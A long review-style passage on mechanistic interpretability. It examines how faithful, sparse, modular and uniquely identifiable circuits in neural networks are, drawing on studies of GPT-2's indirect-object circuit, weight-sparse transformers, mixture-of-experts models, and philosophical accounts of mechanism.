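The researchers also built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full network's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit did worse when they removed heads at random or by role, so ranking the circuits by faithfulness alone would have put the less complete one first.

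Wang and colleagues give the size of this circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but it includes 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, shows that the heads depend on the rest of the network. Deleting the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons that ranked lowest by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, but the name movers' contributions changed sign and the network chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. This doesn't show that the deleted neurons handle names, because their loss may have disturbed the network more generally.

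### One circuit, many scores

The 87% also depends on how the researchers measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
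| Substitute activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence and average those | Much higher |

Simple arithmetic explains the last row. Suppose the full network's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. The circuit's total is 3.5 out of 4.1, or 85%. But averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. With real sentences, Miller and colleagues found some scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore have a good average and still match the network poorly on many sentences.

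A circuit is meant to match the network, so a faithfulness score above 100% isn't a success. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%. A score can exceed 100% when the circuit leaves out parts that work against the behaviour, as the negative name movers do.

Some of the choices mainly change which question is being asked. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. It calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting activations to zero destroys this information, so the connection that supplies it has to be in the circuit. Substituting activations from another input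 preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Both circuits are correct, but for different tasks. Similarly, researchers studying how GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next should set activations to zero, while those studying only how it predicts which name should replace activations with their averages.

That defence doesn't apply to every row of the table. Averaging before dividing rather than after changes the score a great deal, but the choice has nothing to do with what the network is doing. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same, so the papers' faithfulness scores can't be ranked against one another.

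### Passing and failing

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests of what an ideal circuit would do:

- On a random input, the circuit should outscore the full network about as often as the network outscores it.
- With the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full network's performance.
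- Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a path that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits that researchers had compiled by hand passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained transformers. Of these, one that continues repeated sequences passed the last two tests, and one that completes Python documentation passed only the last. The indirect object circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

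These tests are very strict. A circuit that kept 99% of the network's preference on every sentence would fail the first test, because its preference would always be weaker than the full network's. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when those were 90% as large as the whole network. But removing about 20% of its connections had little effect, as did removing about 50% of the connections in the circuit that compares years.

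Together, the results suggest that Wang and colleagues found something real, but that its boundary is partly arbitrary. The arbitrary boundary is a problem for listing the circuit's components, but much less of a problem for the claim that some heads matter far more than others.

### A hundred neurons for a verb

Attention heads are large parts, so a circuit with few heads can look sparse even if each head does a lot of computation. Arora and colleagues tested causal sparsity with much smaller parts, the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the network should give "like" a higher probability than "likes". They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating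 those 200 also removed nearly all of the preference for the correct form.

The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is less than 0.05% of them. This easily meets the standard suggested earlier (1% of the neurons for 90% of the behaviour), although the new sentences had the same structure as the old ones.

Earlier researchers thought neurons were a poor basis for circuits because they had usually measured the MLP's output after its second matrix. By that point, each neuron's contribution is spread over thousands of axes that have no special status. Measuring there increased the number of parts the circuits needed by a factor of about 100. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents.

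inneratom-ai found that large models need far more neurons, a hundred thousand or more per token, because it required the network to keep making good predictions of whatever came next. Arora and colleagues required it to preserve only the difference between two forms of one verb, with the other neurons held at their averages. They also ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept running. Wang and colleagues had ablated heads and left the MLPs alone, so in neither study did a tiny fraction of the whole network produce the behaviour.

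A circuit consists of connections as well as parts. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is not sparse in any everyday sense. For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Steering changed the top answer for every group except the one labelled "state". They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

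### Networks trained to be sparse

Researchers can also train models to be sparse, with most weights set to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code and, after every training step, zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task when every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or "dense", models that predicted code equally well.

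One circuit closes Python strings, which can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The model's first MLP layer produces two signals, one that marks any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

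This comes closer to an engineer's circuit than anything researchers have found in a dense model, but the model was trained to be sparse. It shows that a network can close strings with very few parts. If anything, the 16-fold gap is evidence that dense networks spread the same task across more parts. Gao and colleagues say that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, and they don't expect to train leading models this way.

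They do offer some evidence that dense models work similarly. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a particular dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. But they trained the bridges to make the two models correspond, so this is weaker evidence than a match between separately trained models would be.

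Other comparisons are less encouraging. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The connections in their circuits sometimes overlapped little more than expected by chance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights make sense individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

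Removing weights after training doesn't make circuits smaller either. One of the OpenAI researchers wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights naturally imply sparse circuits if you treat the model's neurons and residual channels as its features. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on vision transformers, which classify images. In the dense network, the circuit for one class of image used about 20% of the nodes. After 70% of the weights were pruned, the circuits were slightly larger. Small circuits seem to require a network trained to work with few connections.

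### Circuits that the network doesn't use

Even in a sparse model, a small circuit may misrepresent what the network does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then ran the search algorithm on a nonsense task. Given a sentence like "when Rita went out", the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No model had learned to do this. The algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

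The algorithm could do this because it chose what to ablate. A comment below the essay explains that, in a large network, a search can find ablations that would each do damage alone but together cancel out in exactly the way needed. The search then builds a new machine from the network's parts instead of isolating one that was already there. Drori also found nodes that meant something different in the circuit than in the full model.

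A further experiment shows why the choice of test prompts matters. The model had to continue sentences about two people with the pronoun for the first one. In every example Drori used to search for circuits, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second method, but many of the circuits gave that pronoun a probability close to zero.

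Drori used zero ablation because it produced smaller circuits, but now suspects that using averages would have been more faithful. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training. It applies less directly to the verb circuits, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects and kept the top ones, without optimizing the set to get the right answer. The commenter suspects that recent work on neurons has a similar problem but hasn't checked. Ablating random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the parts outside a circuit would be a good test, since a circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation should then fail.

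### "Necessary and sufficient"

Gao and colleagues call their circuits "necessary and sufficient" because the model can still do the tasks when only the circuit is left, and does much worse when the circuit is removed. Neuroscientists make the same claim when switching a group of cells on produces a behaviour and switching it off prevents it. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, accepts that such experiments are legitimate but denies that they explain the behaviour. If activating a circuit makes a cat chase a mouse, the experimenter has learned what an experimenter can do to cause the chase. Gomez-Marin therefore says the sufficient condition "belongs more to us than to the cat". The condition also holds only in a context that nobody can fully describe, and it doesn't explain why the cat chases mice at all.

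The point about context is weaker for neural networks, since researchers can record every activation and repeat a run exactly. But it still matters, because a network with most of its parts frozen at their averages is in a state it never reaches on its own, and Drori's nonsense circuit was sufficient only in such a state.

A better reply is that the best circuit research also predicts new behavior, in addition to testing necessity and sufficiency. Wang and colleagues had concluded that GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, so mentioning Mary twice as well should cause more errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the network rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

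In a less obvious example from Gao and colleagues, a circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could predict it because they knew what the circuit's parts calculate, not only which parts are necessary. That knowledge is much closer to the kind of understanding Gomez-Marin wants.

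Biologists know how the roughly 30 neurons in the lobster's stomach are connected, but they still can't fully explain how the circuit works, because one circuit can produce very different behaviours and different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Cobb's history concludes that a wiring diagram is not enough without a theory, but that small circuits are the best place to develop one.

Another of Gomez-Marin's complaints, that experimenters can call anything they measure a behaviour, is harder to answer. Drori's algorithm found a circuit for a task that no model had ever learned. "Indirect object identification" is a much more sensible category, but it too is a set of 15 templates that researchers wrote, and GPT-2 may not handle those sentences as a distinct group.

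## Modularity: can the parts be separated?

The words "module" and "circuit" suggest parts like the components of a radio, which can be bought separately, end at their casings, have one function each and would work just as well in another radio. Olah and colleagues reinforced these connotations by describing a dog head as "assembled" from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, since people assemble things from parts that already exist. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so a finished snout detector did not exist before the network began to form a dog-head detector.

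A sparse circuit need not have a clear boundary, work on its own, or serve only one task. The boundary of GPT-2's indirect object circuit is partly arbitrary, nobody has seen the circuit work without the MLPs around it, and a second task could use the same heads. Researchers can test for modularity by removing a group of parts and checking whether this disturbs only the task the group serves.

### Watchmakers and bacteria

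In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon argued that we should expect separable parts even in things that nobody designed. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches with 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished piece of work to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of a call as each part is added, Tempus finishes only about one in 23,000 of the watches he starts. Hora finishes nine in ten of the units he starts and loses little work when the phone rings. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when they have stable intermediate forms.

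The argument applies only weakly to neural networks. Training adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and an unhelpful adjustment doesn't undo all the earlier ones, so stable units offer less of an advantage. The parable is also about building a watch, not about whether the watch can run with a part missing. Hora's watch contains 111 stable units and would probably stop if he took one out.

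The biologist Uri Alon offers evidence from real organisms. *Book Review*, an essay on the second edition of Alon's textbook on biological circuits, begins with an engineer who refused to analyse an electronic circuit that a biologist had evolved on a computer, because nobody had designed it to be understandable. The reviewer used to think the same of organisms and deep neural networks, and changed their mind partly because of Alon's findings about gene networks.

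In the bacterium *E. coli*, proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, including the genes for other transcription factors. Alon analysed a network of 424 nodes and 519 such connections. A random network of that size would have about 1.2 nodes that regulate themselves, but the real one has 40. It also has 42 feed-forward loops, in which X acts on Y and both act on Z, compared with 1.7 expected by chance. These loops can filter out short signals. If Z needs both X and Y, for example, a brief pulse of X ends before Y has built up, and Z stays off.

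Alon calls such recurring patterns motifs, but Dehghani (2026), in *Field closure, ice neurons, and when a dendrite is a motif*, points out that scientists use the word both for a subgraph that occurs more often than chance predicts and for a small unit that performs an operation. Growth rules can produce a frequent subgraph without any selection for an operation. For example, the dark channels in pond ice branch much like nerve cells but perform none of their functions. Alon avoids this objection for *E. coli* by analysing what the loops do, but someone who only counted patterns in a neural network would not.

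A motif can be useful without being separable. A knitted jumper repeats the same stitch thousands of times, but cutting one can unravel the rest. Alon's evidence is a good reason to expect that people can understand systems nobody designed, but a much weaker reason to expect that people can separate those systems into parts.

### Free wiring and shared weights

Brains have a reason to be modular that neural networks lack. Long connections take up space and energy, and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work suggesting that pressure to minimize connections causes modularity in biology. Neural activity also takes energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons lets most neurons stay inactive. An ordinary transformer requires the same arithmetic however many neurons are active. Every layer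 reads from the same residual stream, so a connection across forty layers takes no more computation than a connection across one.

A network also has a limited number of weights and a huge number of tasks, so training can benefit from using the same weights for several tasks. Software engineers like this sort of reuse, and they would describe a program as modular if it had one multiplication routine that was called from many places. But deleting that routine would break everything that calls it. Reuse therefore counts in favour of modularity in the programmer's sense but against the proposition about removal.

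### Clusters of weights

Early researchers looked for modules in the pattern of a network's connections. Filan and colleagues treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link whose strength was the weight's absolute size. An algorithm then sorted the neurons into 12 groups, trying to keep strong links inside them. The score for a division into groups X₁ to X₁₂ was

n-cut = Σ (link strength leaving Xᵢ) / (total link strength of the neurons in Xᵢ)

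A score of 0 would mean the groups were completely separate. Untrained networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of an average group's link strength led outside it.

Trained networks were usually more clusterable than untrained ones. But a network with a few large weights and many small ones can form clusters by accident, so the researchers also compared each trained network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout were often more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Results for small image networks were mixed, while large ones trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 copies. An earlier paper from the group, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), nevertheless described its trained networks as "still rather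 monolithic in an absolute sense".

The researchers also tried to induce clusters by giving networks two digits side by side. A network that had to add two unrelated digits could process each half separately. It became more clusterable relative to its shuffled copies than a network that saw two digits of the same kind, but not in absolute terms.

These results show that training leaves some structure in the weights, but they reveal little about function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that "modularity" in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by it. A large weight between two features also doesn't show that the network uses that connection. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features which never interact on real text can still have large weights between them, because all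 features share a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart.

### Learning to add twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) defined modules by their function. They froze a trained network and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, aiming to preserve performance on one task with as few weights as possible. They then asked whether the network uses different weights for different functions and the same weights for the same function.

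The networks mostly did the first but not the second. In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d (keeping only the last two digits). One addition routine would have been enough, but a recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, learned two. With only the weights that the mask kept for a + b, it got every a + b sum right but only 1% of the c + d sums, the same as guessing. With only the other weights, accuracy was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d.

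The 2% and 100% results are the most convincing part of the study because nobody had optimized the leftover weights to compute c + d. A search for a mask, by contrast, can create a computation that the network doesn't use, as Drori later found with circuits.

Image classifiers had weights that mattered mainly for a single class. Removing the weights specific to aeroplanes made one classifier label aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

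So these networks were separable because they failed to reuse their parts. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network would have to send different inputs to the same weights and put them in the same format. They studied small networks, mostly on artificial tasks, and a language model's attention heads are much better at moving information.

### Heads that serve two tasks

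Later work on language models did find reuse. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect object task with one in which the model reads a list, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the pencil's colour. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of the 32 attention heads in either circuit (78%) belonged to both. Most of the heads that copy the name in one task also copy the colour in the other.

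The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The heads that steer it away from the wrong name in the name task were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is strong evidence that the shared heads form a working unit, because the researchers used their knowledge of one task to predict how to repair the other.

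The 78% figure isn't typical of any two tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose a pair that they expected to need similar steps. They note that the circuit for completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) also points out that a shared head may function differently in each task, either by responding to different facts or by affecting later parts differently.

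*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested the proposition about removal more directly, on six tasks and five models. When circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The first gap is small partly because MLP layers are such large parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, they are about 4% of the parts but make up as much as 41% of a circuit, and removing an entire layer can lower accuracy on almost any task.

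Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied more between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for an average example. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the method. The two methods also produced different circuits. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), their circuits for the *same* task scored 0.23, while one method's circuits for two *different* tasks scored 0.56. A circuit's boundary is hard to trust when it depends more on the choice of method than on the choice of task.

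### Language, logic, objects and people

The best recent evidence for modularity comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). Different networks in the human brain support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. The researchers assembled 46 tasks from these four domains, took six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and estimated which 0.1% of each model's MLP neurons mattered most for each task. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

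They then disabled each task's top neurons by patching in activations from a version of the problem with a different answer. The table shows how far accuracy fell on *other* tasks:

| Neurons disabled | Fall on tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

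With a tolerance of 1%, only the language neurons pass. Disabling the other groups still does most of its damage in their own domains, so the models are partly modular. The study also doesn't divide up the whole network, since it doesn't establish what the neurons outside each top 0.1% do.

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which could explain some of the overlap. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent many of these words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that similar words don't fully explain the overlap, though GPT-2 probably also represents the words less precisely. A separate check of how similar the prompts were in meaning supported the same conclusion.

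These models specialized without any pressure to save energy. Han and colleagues conclude that specialization doesn't require such pressure, which weakens the argument that networks with unconstrained wiring have no reason to specialize.

Other comparisons reach different conclusions about where the divisions are. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that circuits for arithmetic and grammar overlap little and perform poorly on each other's tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared tasks about the form of language with tasks that use language to do something else. It found that the mechanisms for the two kinds of task were not dissociated when judged by overlap, and it found evidence against a single region for all language tasks.

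### Experts

Mixture-of-experts models seem to be modular by design, since their MLP layers are divided into experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model label hundreds of these experts and concluded that they specialize in narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad fields like law or chemistry, as the name "expert" suggests. They also found that single neurons in experts identified concepts better than single neurons in dense models. That comparison somewhat favours the experts, because it used the best result from any expert in any layer, on tokens that the router had already sorted.

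Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialized neurons across different experts. For each of several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Of the neurons specific to one kind of text, 66–83% were in just 13–23% of the experts, but those experts also held neurons for other kinds, so the architecture's division into experts matches the division between subjects only roughly.

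The degree of specialization varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured whether experts preferred Hebrew or English text. In a Qwen model, 56% of experts preferred one of the two languages, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

The number of modules can also depend on the researcher. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sorts neurons into however many modules the user requests. One of the modules covered algorithmic programming when the user requested ten, but it split into several when the user requested twenty, including one for analysing and debugging code. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, and it is equally unclear which division reflects the network's own structure.

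### What would make a circuit one thing?

In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (November 2026), CarolusRenniusVitellius approached the boundary problem by comparing training to evolution. In this view, called "circuit Darwinism", circuits are "units of selection" that training favours or eliminates, and a circuit might even influence training in ways that preserve it. The author first thought that where a circuit ends was a detail to settle later, but now considers it the main problem. The theory's predictions change greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

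Circuits are harder to tell apart than animals. An animal has a skin and dies as a whole, whereas training adjusts each of a model's weights separately. If the same attention head copies names in one task and colours in another, both tasks affect how training changes it, and it isn't obvious whether one circuit or two survived training.

The essay proposes working backwards from the intuition that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together". Researchers would look for parts that training selects together and draw the circuit's boundary around them. The author calls this synthesis incomplete, but it is attractive because the boundary would depend on how the network was trained instead of on prompts somebody wrote. This method should exclude Drori's circuit for the nonsense task, for example, because training never rewarded any model for doing that task.

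Researchers would still have to decide how large the parts should be. Zhou and colleagues followed three families of mixture-of-experts models through training. During the main phase, the ranking of experts by importance stayed fairly stable from one saved copy of a model to the next, while the ranking of neurons kept changing. An expert could therefore look like a lasting unit even while training was changing which of its neurons were most important.

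## Mechanism: is there one correct account of how the network works?

Researchers who disagree about where a circuit ends usually still assume that the network works in some definite way, which they call its mechanism. In recent philosophy of science, the standard definition is that a mechanism consists of entities and activities organized so that they produce some phenomenon. This definition comes from a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to neural networks, where a mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts, say how they affect one another, and show how their organization gives rise to the phenomenon. A complete list of a language model's matrix multiplications would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

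The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies scientists use to discover mechanisms. Decomposition means breaking a phenomenon into simpler functions, such as dividing the Dallas question into finding the state and finding its capital. Localization means assigning each function to a part of the system, such as a group of "Texas" features. Both are heuristics, so they can fail. A scientist who uses them may divide a system into neat parts even if it isn't organized that way.

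### Clocks, enzymes and a research community

In *Causal concepts in biology*, Ross found that biologists usually use the word "mechanism" to compare a living system to a machine, such as a clock or a car engine. First, a mechanism is a whole that scientists can break down into causal parts. Second, biologists expect an account of a mechanism to be very detailed. A textbook that Ross quotes says a complete account of an enzyme's mechanism must include every substrate and regulator, the structure of every intermediate and the rate of each conversion, and adds that probably no enzyme is understood that well. Third, biologists describe mechanisms with verbs of force and motion, as when a cofactor "activates" an enzyme, which "binds" to a molecule and "splices" off a piece.

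Ross points out that such verbs make it seem that people know more than the fact that one thing causes another. Interpretability researchers use many of them. For example, the circuit for "Mary" and "John" has "name movers" and "S-inhibition heads", although each of these heads computes a weighted mixture and adds it to the residual stream.

"Mechanistic" has drifted further from the biological use. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four senses of it in interpretability research:

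| Sense | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms leading from a network's input to its output through its internal activations |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that grew out of Olah's research and the AI safety movement |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

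Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. In the broad technical sense, a probe is mechanistic even though it doesn't identify causes. Only the narrow technical sense resembles the biologists' idea, but it is less strict, because a causal mechanism in this sense is a function that turns some variables into others, and that function could be a single step with no parts and hardly any detail.

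Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires an explanation to follow the whole causal chain from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work in the field. Induction heads, for example, help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it. This explanation leaves out how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended "B" to its prediction.

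The word "mechanism" implies more than any of these definitions. A clock has one mechanism, and anyone who studies its gears will understand how it keeps time. Using the word for a neural network suggests that there is one real organization to find and that whoever finds it will understand the system. Either of these claims could be true without the other.

### Why look for a mechanism at all

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that most work on explaining AI answers narrow questions one at a time, such as which inputs mattered most for a particular decision. Researchers can't use those answers to predict how the system will behave in untested situations. Kästner and Crook think researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by working out how the parts function together.

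One example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text. If someone sticks a label that reads "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An airport scanner with the same weakness could miss a weapon. A method that highlighted the apple's label as important would be right, but it wouldn't explain why the label influenced CLIP more than the fruit did. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

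The example is a good argument for looking inside networks, but it doesn't show that there is only one correct account. Kästner and Crook want to know how a system works as a whole, but in this case it was enough to know about one kind of neuron. Current methods are also far from explaining a whole system. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one specific token, not a behaviour that develops over a long answer.

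Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to defending the connotation. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** they are about the neural network, not the larger software system that uses it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to real entities, not convenient fictions.
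- **Causal-mechanistic:** they trace a continuous chain of causes without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show that they are wrong.

They also hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behaviour in terms of its learned structure, and argue that this account is unique. They use "explanatory faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. This is more demanding than faithfulness in the usual sense, which compares only outputs.

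But matching activations can't single out one useful explanation. An exact copy of the network would match perfectly without explaining anything. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and there may be many equally good ways to do that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They say the best explanation depends on the concepts a person starts with and what the person wants to do. For example, someone who needs a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants to steer the model roughly. So even if the ur-explanation is unique, the explanations people can use may not be.

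### Many levels, or many rivals

Williams and colleagues object to the assumption they call the "One True Decomposition". They find it in reviews that describe the field's goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" or carving networks "at their joints". The assumption also affects how researchers interpret their results, since feature splitting looks like a failure of SAEs only if there is a correct number of features to find.

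In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. Someone studying a circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while someone studying the cell explains the firing by its ion channels. Neither description is more real or more mechanistic. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models that divide the same system differently and serve different aims. Researchers would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs might not be the best for detecting deception.

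This view is convincing when the accounts are at different levels, because they can all be true. An account of ion channels, for example, is compatible with an account of circuits. The view is less helpful when two accounts at the same level, offered for the same purpose, conflict over which parts do what.

### 45,543 readings of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the field's own tests, applied to one behaviour of one network, always rule out all but one explanation. It borrows the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value.

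They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including these:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

In the first of two strategies, the researchers looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible subgraph on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

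One neuron can have two labels. Suppose its activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Both labels can remain valid as long as other neurons supply whatever the later layers need.

The second strategy started from an algorithm. The researchers took two candidate formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the formula, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula, so the tests could not show which algorithm the network was running or where in the network it ran.

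As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than about four gates didn't reduce it further. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might leave less room for rival explanations. But a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

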